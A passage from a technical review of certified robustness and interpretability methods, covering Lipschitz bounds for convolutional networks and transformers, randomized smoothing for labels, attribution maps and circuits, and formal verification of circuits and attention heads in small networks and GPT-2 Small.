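Unconstrained networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network that Serrurier and colleagues trained on ImageNet reached 75 per cent. On ImageNet, training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. Progress on ImageNet has also been modest at the small radius. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, certified 40.7 per cent with the help of generated images. LipNeXt did not use generated images, but it needed 2 billion parameters to gain half a point over BRONet. At a radius of 1 the gain was larger, from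 14.2 to 22.4 per cent.

These figures are only as reliable as the constant L used to compute them. Brau and colleagues warn that the usual way of estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 2 per cent too low, the radius is 22 per cent too large. In one demonstration, a flawed certifier classed 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits as safe at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius.

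### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

Images of different classes in the standard datasets are much farther apart than these radii, so a classifier with perfect certified accuracy exists, and the task does not explain the gap in accuracy. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proposes that networks that compute piecewise-linear functions are poorly suited to tight certificates.

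With two classes, the network needs only a single score, choosing class A if it is positive and class B if it is negative. The certified radius is the score's absolute value divided by L. Suppose the score is max(x₁, x₂), for which L = 1. Class B then fills the quarter of the plane where both inputs are negative, and the decision boundary has a corner at the origin. At (0.9, 0.9) the nearest boundary point is the corner, 1.27 away, but the certified radius is only 0.9. Points with a certified radius of 1 lie on straight lines, while points 1 away from the corner lie on an arc.

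The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the maximum of d inputs, no point whose inputs are all between 0 and 1 gets a certified radius of 1, yet only 79 per cent of these points are within a distance of 1 of class B when d is 2, and only 0.25 per cent when d is 10.

Leino proves that any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by one with exact certificates. In the example, that function would use √(x₁² + x₂²) where both inputs are positive. A piecewise-linear network can only approximate this curve with many small flat pieces, which uses up capacity, so Leino suggests smooth activation functions instead.

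Corners are probably not the main obstacle at present, though. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a piecewise-linear network with a constant of 1 that certified almost all of CIFAR-10's training images at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on new images at every radius.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

Prach and Lampert argue that a lack of data limits robust classifiers. They prove that, for any number of training examples, there are problems where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfect robust classifier exists, but no method can learn a robust one that does much better than guessing.

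In their construction, each input has d numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a random table assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to every combination of these values. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny amount δ. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number with a change of size δ. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the table. For 1,000 training examples, the construction sets d to 17, which gives 65,536 combinations, and the examples cover at most about 1.5 per cent of them. On the rest, the classifier's robust accuracy averages no more than 50 per cent, so its overall average stays below 51 per cent.

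The theorem shows only that such a gap is possible, because photographs are not labelled by a random table. To test whether CIFAR-10 resembles the construction, Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2 per cent of the variation, but an ordinary network still classified 85 per cent of test images correctly. A bounded network cannot use such faint patterns, because the differences between images are too small to produce a large margin. With only the 16 strongest and 2,560 weakest components, ordinary accuracy was 86 per cent and certified accuracy was 35 per cent.

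Doubling the number of training images, with total training held constant, added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 62 to 92 per cent would take 64 times as many images, and probably more, because the gains shrink at high accuracy. More training on the same images helped much less. The same network design reached 93.2 per cent ordinary accuracy with one training loss and 61.7 per cent certified accuracy with another, so the design was not the limit.

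The LipNeXt results fit this explanation. On the original CIFAR-10 images, quadrupling the network's size raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent at 108/255. With generated images added, doubling the size again improved certified accuracy at every radius.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In standard dot-product attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(xᵢ·xⱼ), leaving aside the learned matrices. Suppose each vector is a single number and three tokens have the values 0, 100 and −100. The first token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. If its value rises to 0.01, the weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output jumps to about 57.5.

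If the other two tokens have values s and −s, the slope at zero is (1 + 2s²)/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope grows with the spread of the other tokens, which has no limit, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove the general result in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model has finitely many possible inputs, so its constant is finite in practice, though it can still be very large. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the constant of one attention layer with bounded inputs grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If each of 32 layers contributed a factor of 100, their product would be 10⁶⁴.

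Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, keeps the inputs to attention bounded but is very sensitive when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Implementations usually add a small number to the variance before taking the square root and dividing by it. If that number is 0.00001, the layer can still stretch distances by a factor of about 316.

Kim and colleagues give attention a finite Lipschitz constant by replacing the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ with the negative squared distance −|xᵢ − xⱼ|². In the example, the first token then gives nearly all its weight to itself, so its output moves about as far as it does. Their bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove that a class of transformers with built-in Lipschitz limits can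 approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class, regardless of the number of tokens. Their proof does not guarantee that training will find such an approximation.

### A language model with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) maintained a bound throughout training. An ordinary residual connection outputs x + block(x), so even a block with a constant of 1 can double distances, and ten such blocks can multiply them by 1,024. For a model with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues instead used (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)block(x), which keeps the constant at 1. They also removed layer normalization and divided attention's dot products by the vectors' dimension d rather than by √d. With this scaling, attention has a bounded constant if the vectors it receives are bounded.

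Newhouse and colleagues limited the weights by using Muon, an optimizer that makes all the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. An update's largest singular value is then at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix of norm w stops growing when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix whose norm starts below 10 stays below 10. AdamW, a more common optimizer, has no such limit. They also tried stricter methods, such as spectral normalization and a cap that lowers only the singular values above a chosen maximum. Across 2,400 training runs on small models, Muon achieved a lower loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

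A transformer with 2 million parameters and a sensitivity bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. It had a lower loss than a published baseline, though the baseline may not have been well tuned. The larger test used models with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
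|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline's accuracy after training on four times as much text, but its bound is too loose to certify anything useful. By the margin formula, a lead of 10 over the runner-up gives a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶³. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so changing a number near 1 by that little has no effect, and the certified neighbourhood contains practically nothing but the original input.

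Even the bound of 10 is weak for text. Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves its vector by about 1.4 in the paper's measure, so under the bound the scores could move by up to about 14. Their typical size in this model is at most about 8, so the bound cannot rule out a different prediction.

10²⁶⁴ is a worst case that the model probably never approaches. Newhouse and colleagues calculate how large the activations could become if every layer stretched its input as much as its weights allow. With weight norms of 16, one multilayer perceptron could multiply the size of its input by 227. They use these sizes to bound attention's sensitivity, which grows with the size of its inputs, so each overestimate enlarges the next. But across 393,000 tokens, no activation entry exceeded 160, which suggests that the layers don't all stretch the same direction.

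This evidence is indirect, because a function can have small values and still change quickly. For example, tanh(1,000x) never exceeds 1, but near zero it changes 1,000 times as fast as x. The contrast with 148,480 also depends on the choice of baseline, since another ordinary model in the same comparison had a largest entry of only 1,464 and was 37.4 per cent accurate. A better test would measure how far the outputs move under deliberate attacks. Newhouse and colleagues did this for two small image classifiers that were both 45 per cent accurate but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

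Work published in 2026 limits the weights of language models mainly to stabilize training. *Musec* (2026) found that the norms of a model's weight matrices reached 300 to 400 under plain Muon at a high learning rate, and kept them below 10 by clipping. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies a related constraint to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Such limits are too loose for certificates, since the norms multiply to 10⁴⁸ in a model with 24 layers and two matrices of norm 10 in each. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

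### Bounds near one input

A local bound limits a network's sensitivity only within a chosen neighbourhood of one input, so extreme cases elsewhere don't affect it. In the attention example, the slope of 6,667 is irrelevant to an input whose values are all close to 1. The bound can also be smaller when a token already gives nearly all its attention weight to one other token, because small changes to the input then hardly affect the weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses this to derive a local bound that was tighter than earlier ones for every attention head of a large vision transformer. Because a local bound must hold throughout the neighbourhood, it could be small inside one of the stable regions described earlier, but it would have to rise sharply once the neighbourhood crossed the region's edge.

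Starting the bound at an activation instead of the input also avoids most of the layers. *WARP* (2026) corrects a transformer's errors on chosen sentences by changing one weight matrix, then certifies a radius around each sentence's activation. The bound involves only two weight matrices and no attention. This certificate guarantees the processing link for the last part of the network, but it doesn't show which edits to the sentence would keep the activation within the radius.

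Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a certificate for text has to be stated as a number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a classifier's margin can change when one character is inserted, deleted or replaced. The classifier applies a convolution to a few neighbouring characters at a time, so one edit changes only a few of the convolution's outputs. If the margin is 2.7 and each edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can't change the label.

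On news articles, their classifier was 74.8 per cent accurate, with 38.8 per cent certified against one edit and 13.9 per cent against two. They also tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, and the classifier withstood all of them on 62.1 per cent of texts. The bound therefore failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were safe against one edit. On film reviews, enforcing the bound lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 66.6 per cent, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7 per cent.

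*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a July 2026 review, still uses this convolutional classifier as an example of certified robustness for language models. Extending the method to transformers would require a bound on attention that works with edit distance and another on the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens. A single typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so one edited character may replace several tokens.

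## What can repeated random sampling guarantee about an explanation?

Sensitivity bounds built up layer by layer are too loose to certify anything useful about a large transformer. Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without examining the layers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. Moving the input slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot easily change the most common answer. Researchers have applied randomized smoothing to class labels, attribution maps and circuits.

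### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the answers.
3. Output the most common answer, and convert its share of the votes, p, into a certified radius.

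If there are only two possible answers, the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 this is 2.33, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. For p = 0.5 the radius is zero. With more than two answers and a runner-up share of q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The formula comes from a worst case. A change δ to the input shifts every noisy copy by δ. The winner loses the most votes if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone. The argument requires no assumption about the network, so, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, the bound holds for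 any architecture, including transformers.

No one can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for its share. They abstain if that limit is one half or less. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1 per cent per input. For the same share of votes, a smaller sample gives a smaller radius. With σ = 0.25, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 certify a radius of 0.57, but 99 out of 100 certify only 0.34.

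On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier certified 37 per cent of test images at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4 per cent for the much newer LipNeXt. But each certificate took 110 seconds, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 to 44 per cent as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* first turns the scores in an attribution map into yes-or-no decisions. For each noisy copy of an image, the method marks the K per cent of pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant. It then counts the votes for each pixel separately, and certifies the pixel as important or unimportant if that label gets more than a share τ of the votes. Otherwise it abstains. Every certified pixel has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). The paper's usual settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, give a radius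 of 0.10 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The function max(x₁, x₂) shows why abstaining is useful. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient attributes the output entirely to x₁, but x₁ is larger in only 52 per cent of the noisy copies, so the method certifies neither input.

A radius of 0.10 is small. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could move a 224 by 224 image about 120 times as far.

The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's theorem states. Within the radius, most noisy copies will still give a certified pixel the same label, but the majority may be slim. A pixel with 76 per cent of the votes could drop to 51 per cent at the edge of the radius, where the procedure would abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstentions in a similar way when the vote is on a class label.

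The paper tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. For maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came second. It passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among each layer's neurons by fixed rules. Plain gradients and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE averages over 6,000 random masks, so its stability is not surprising, but certifying one of its maps takes 600,000 runs of the network.

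When the paper raised τ to 0.95, which would give a larger radius, the certified share fell to zero for every method because the sample was too small. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95 per cent would win all 100 votes 0.6 per cent of the time. This exceeds the permitted error of 0.1 per cent, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify a pixel.

A map can also have many certified pixels and still be uninformative. If a method ranks the pixels at random and K is 10, each pixel is unimportant in 90 per cent of the copies. With enough samples, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. Gradient maps computed at the last layer of ResNet-18 similarly had very high certified shares because they formed almost the same grid pattern every time. The paper's test for such cases places four images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the certified important pixels lie in the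 correct image. These gradient maps did no better than chance, while RISE and LRP came close to a perfect score at K = 10.

### Does the vote describe the original network?

The certificate applies to the result of the vote, which may differ from the network's explanation of the original image. Suppose a gradient map correctly ranks x₂ first when x₂ is within 0.01 of 0.5, and x₁ first everywhere else. If the original input has x₂ = 0.5, noise with σ = 0.15 moves x₂ out of that narrow range in 95 per cent of the copies. The vote therefore certifies x₁ as the more important number, although x₂ is more important for the original input. An adversarial example, the kind of input people would most want explained correctly, may lie in such a narrow region.

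With σ = 0.15, a noisy copy of a 224 by 224 image is typically about 58 away from the original, more than 500 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues note that the set of natural images hardly overlaps with the set of noisy ones, so they train the classifier on noisy images. For a network without such training, the vote may mainly describe its behaviour on a kind of image that was not in its training data.

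*What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out that a faithful explanation of a sensitive model should also be sensitive. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that making an explanation more robust can make it less faithful for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They also prove that a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing.

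Defenders of smoothing rely mostly on experiments. The pixel-level paper reports a Deletion test that removed the certified important pixels from the original images. With input-layer maps from LRP and RISE, the network's confidence in the right class fell steeply after the first deletion. This suggests that the pixels matter to the original network, but the test compares certified maps only with one another, so it doesn't show how much smoothing reduces faithfulness. The test can also mislead. Deleting the pixels in the grid patterns produced by maps from ResNet-18's last layer also lowered confidence sharply, probably because the deletions themselves disrupted the image.

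*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* measured how well smoothed gradient maps for handwritten digits predicted changes in the network's output. As smoothing increased, the prediction error fell and then rose. A little smoothing can therefore make a map more stable and, by this measure, more faithful, probably because a plain gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, while an average covers larger ones.

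*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that smoothing slightly lowered the scores of some methods on ordinary tests of faithfulness but raised them on tests that add noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed maps overfit to non-robust features, which are patterns that a small change can reverse. This justifies smoothing only if the network does not use those patterns, because a map that leaves out patterns the network uses is less faithful, however stable it is.

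Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose measuring the "explanation gap" between the smoothed and original networks by comparing how much fine detail the two networks' maps contain. This comparison detects lost detail but not misplaced importance, because two maps can be equally detailed yet highlight different objects. Their remedy is to train the network with a smoother version of ReLU, which makes its plain gradient maps less grainy.

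Another way to avoid the problem is to make predictions with the smoothed classifier itself, so that the certificate applies to the system in use. Each prediction then requires many runs, and the predictions are less accurate.

### Sampling the original network instead

In response to the objection, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) drop the smoothing in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They ask a different question about stability: if an explanation selects parts of an input that are enough for a prediction, does adding a few more parts change the prediction? In one photograph, a vision transformer recognized a loggerhead turtle from patches that the tool LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef".

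An earlier method certified such explanations for a smoothed model that averages over random deletions of patches, keeping each patch with probability λ. Its certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) added patches. Covering two added patches requires λ = 0.25, which deletes three quarters of the image on average and greatly reduces accuracy.

Jin and colleagues instead add random sets of up to r patches and run the original model on each result. The share of sets that leave the prediction unchanged is the stability rate. To estimate it within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, they need

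N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this is about 1,520, whatever the size of the model.

The result applies to the original network, but it does not cover every possible addition. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add at most three of the others. If exactly one of these changed the prediction, 1,520 random samples would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues also claim to certify that no addition changes the prediction when every sample agrees, but their theorem shows only that additions that change it are rare.

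### Certifying a circuit against changes to its dataset

The random changes can be something other than normally distributed noise. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) randomly flips entries in a list of human-named concepts that a classifier uses, and measures the certified radius in number of flips. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) randomly deletes examples from the dataset used to find a circuit.

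Researchers usually search for a circuit using inputs that show the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. Replacing a few photographs can change the circuit they find. To find the stable parts, Anani and colleagues delete each photograph with probability 0.6, run an ordinary search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if more than 95 per cent of the searches select it, and as outside if more than 95 per cent leave it out. They abstain on all other components and leave them out of the final circuit.

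Adding, removing or replacing a photograph has no effect on a run that deletes it. If someone makes r such edits and each photograph is deleted with probability p, all the affected photographs are missing from a share pʳ of the runs. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it starts above τ, it keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, so the certified number of edits is

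r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, a certified component keeps at least 55 per cent of the votes after one edit but might have only 31 per cent after two, so the certificate covers one edit. The paper states that the certified circuit would not change, but it proves only that a certified component keeps a majority of the votes. A component with 55 per cent would miss the 95 per cent threshold, so repeating the procedure on the edited dataset would drop it.

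This method does not change the network or its inputs, so researchers can test the certified circuit directly in the original network. Anani and colleagues set every channel outside the circuit to zero and measured how many images of the circuit's class the network still classified correctly. The table gives ResNet-101's best accuracy across a range of circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

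| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The largest relative gain in the table is 56 per cent, on the images chosen to fool classifiers. An earlier abstract, listed by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gave 91 per cent.

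These accuracies are not good evidence that the circuits are faithful. The test includes no images of other classes, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. In the last row, the full network classifies about 7 per cent of the images correctly and the certified circuit about 94 per cent, so the circuit does not reproduce the network's behaviour there. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs to find and test the circuits. The gains in percentage points were smaller with two other ways of scoring channels, and in a vision transformer the two kinds of circuit differed in accuracy by at most about two points.

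In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. In a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit kept 12.9 per cent of the connections and the ordinary one kept 30 per cent. Both were always right on new prompts of the same kind. On a harder version of the task with added distractions, the certified circuit was 91 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 85 per cent.

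Some of the language certificates cover up to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. To reach that number, Anani and colleagues delete each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. At that rate, about 37 per cent of runs have no prompts. A component can exceed the 95 per cent threshold only if the search selects it in at least 86 per cent of those empty runs, so the certificate partly depends on what the search returns when it has no data.

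Even a certificate for many edits covers only the choice of components. If a researcher replaces a crocodile photograph before the search, most of the searches will still select each certified component. But the finished circuit and the full network may give different answers on a photograph that has been invisibly changed. Ruling that out requires a proof about how the circuit behaves on every input near the photograph.

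## Can a circuit claim be proved for every input in a neighbourhood?

Researchers can prove such claims for small networks, using methods called neural network verification. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of the outputs that would disprove the claim. It proves that no allowed input gives such an output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. To cover a continuous neighbourhood, the verifier calculates with ranges of activations.

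### Enclosing every activation

The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. They work out the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, using only the ranges from the layer before. Suppose a network has two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and outputs a − b. The original input is (1.0, 0.5), and each of its two values may change by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
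|---|---|---|
| a | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| b | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| a − b | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The bound proves that the output always exceeds 0.5, but it cannot prove that the output exceeds 0.7, although this is also true. The bound is too wide because it combines the lowest a, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest b, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no single input gives both. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

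Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. Both neurons are always positive here, so a − b = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which gives the true range. If a ReLU neuron could be either on or off, the verifier can check the two cases separately. But every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), the leading tools combine approximate bounds with case splitting. They can handle moderately large image classifiers but still struggle with transformers.

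### Running the circuit beside the model

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to find circuits in image networks. They call a circuit input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the neighbourhood,

where f_G is the output of the full network, f_C is the output of the circuit with everything outside it fixed at chosen values, usually zero, and δ is a tolerance.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both, and bound the difference between the two outputs. In the example above, suppose the circuit is neuron a alone. Its output lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the full network's lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 0.9. With a shared input, the difference is a − (a − b) = b, which is at most 0.7. Only the joint calculation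 can prove the claim for a tolerance of 0.8.

The example also shows why agreement at one input is not enough. With a tolerance of 0.6, the circuit passes at the original input, where the difference is 0.5, but fails at (1.1, 0.4), where the difference is 0.7.

A second kind of claim is that a circuit is patching-robust. This means that its output on the original input stays within δ of the full network's when the components outside the circuit take any activations that a nearby input would give them. For this claim, the joined network has one fixed input and one that varies, and it copies the activations of the outside components from one half to the other.

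This claim is easy to satisfy in a small neighbourhood. The example network outputs 1.0 at the original input. If both neurons take their activations from any one nearby input, the output stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so with a tolerance of 0.25, even a circuit with no neurons passes. Patching-robustness therefore shows that variation in the rest of the network has little effect on the output within the neighbourhood, but the rest of the network may still contribute a lot to it. In a test that combined both claims, one of Hadad and colleagues' searches returned an empty circuit, which they excluded from the results.

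### Searching for a circuit that passes

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Start with the whole network.
2. Take the components one at a time, from the last layer to the first, and remove each one if the verifier proves that the claim still holds without it.
3. Stop when every component has had its turn.

They tested this on four small networks. One classifies photographs (CIFAR-10), one road signs and one handwritten digits. The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. The components were single neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit came from three images. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the claim only on the images themselves. The table compares these sampled circuits with the proved ones.

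| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that held | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Digits | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Road signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

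(The paper lists 31 components for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

All the proved circuits held throughout the neighbourhood, as the search guarantees. The sampled circuits show that agreement on a few images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby ones. But the comparison is uneven, because the sampling search never tested circuits on altered images. A search that looked for altered images on which each candidate circuit failed might have found equally robust circuits much faster, though without a proof.

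The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because for the classifiers it limits only the difference between the circuit's and the network's scores for the right class, to 2.0 for photographs and digits and 5.0 for road signs. A proved circuit could match the network on that score and still choose a different label by scoring another class higher. Hadad and colleagues also tested two other claims on the digits. The claim that the circuit keeps at least half of the winning class's original lead over the runner-up held for 73 per cent of the sampled circuits. The claim that every score stays within 4.0 of the network's held for only 6 per cent.

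Proved circuits get larger as the neighbourhood grows. On the digits, they averaged 14.5 neurons for changes of up to 0.005 and 28.8 for changes of up to 0.05. In TaxiNet, they averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters for changes of up to 0.01, and a circuit that contains almost the whole network explains very little even though it satisfies the claim.

For patching, Hadad and colleagues compared proved circuits with circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average activations. On the digits, 58 per cent of the zero-patched circuits and 56 per cent of the average-patched ones were patching-robust. The proved circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 in the zero-patched ones, probably because activations from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters. The results leave out the 31 per cent of CIFAR-10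 checks on which the verifier ran out of time.

### Small circuits need not be unique

A greedy search can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs p − q + r, where p and q both equal max(0, x), r equals x, and x lies between 0 and 1. Because p and q cancel, the output is always x, and r alone is enough to produce it. But removing any one of the three components changes the output, so the search keeps them all.

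They distinguish four forms of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

- quasi-minimal: the circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks the claim;
- locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it;
- subset-minimal: removing any component or group of components breaks it;
- cardinally minimal: no circuit with fewer components satisfies the claim.

In the example, the three components together are locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

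The greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if the claim is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The claim in the example isn't monotonic, since r passes alone but fails when we add p. Hadad and colleagues prove that a claim combining input- and patching-robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching neighbourhood must contain the input neighbourhood, and whenever two inputs supply activations for different parts of the network, a single input must be able to supply both sets. The second condition fails even in the two-neuron network, where a reaches 1.7 only if x₂ is 0.6 and b reaches 0.7 only if x₂ is 0.4. The experiments meet the first condition, but the paper reports no check of the second.

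A network may have more than one minimal circuit. In another of their examples, a network computes x₂ from two binary inputs. One component passes on x₂ directly. A second computes x₁ and a third computes whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and combining these two results also gives x₂. The two circuits share no component, yet both are minimal and match the network on every input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that formal methods in general certify a circuit's behaviour but do not identify a unique correct circuit. Anani and colleagues also warn that readers may mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

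### Certificates for attention heads

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend verification to attention in language models. (This is not the group that corrected attribution patching.) The paper certifies three claims about the weights that an attention head gives to the tokens:

- the same token, or the same k tokens, always receive the most weight;
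- a chosen group of tokens always receives at least a given share;
- the entropy of the weights, −Σ s log s, stays within a given range. Entropy is low when one token receives nearly all the weight.

The neighbourhood contains every set of token vectors that differs from the original by at most ε in each entry. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and interval bounds discard the dependence between them, as they did with a and b. Zhang and colleagues instead write both quantities as polynomials in the same unknowns, so that shared terms can cancel.

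They also use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds put the first token's weight between 0.45 and 0.6, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's at 0.15 or more. The first two ranges overlap, so the ranges alone don't settle which token has the largest weight. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second, so the first token always has the largest weight.

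Wang and colleagues had earlier identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, as duplicate-token heads, which respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested these and other heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name.

| Head | Sentences with the expected attention | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | Certified at ε = 0.001 | Certified at ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
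| 0.1 | 36 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 58% | 3% | 0% |

The paper presents the gap between 100 and 1.7 per cent as a difference that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal. But the two heads already differed on the unaltered sentences, where one showed the expected attention in 60 cases and the other in 36. Head 0.5 is a better example of such a difference, because it was almost indistinguishable from head 0.10 on single inputs, yet its certified share was 58 per cent at the smallest radius and 3 per cent at the next.

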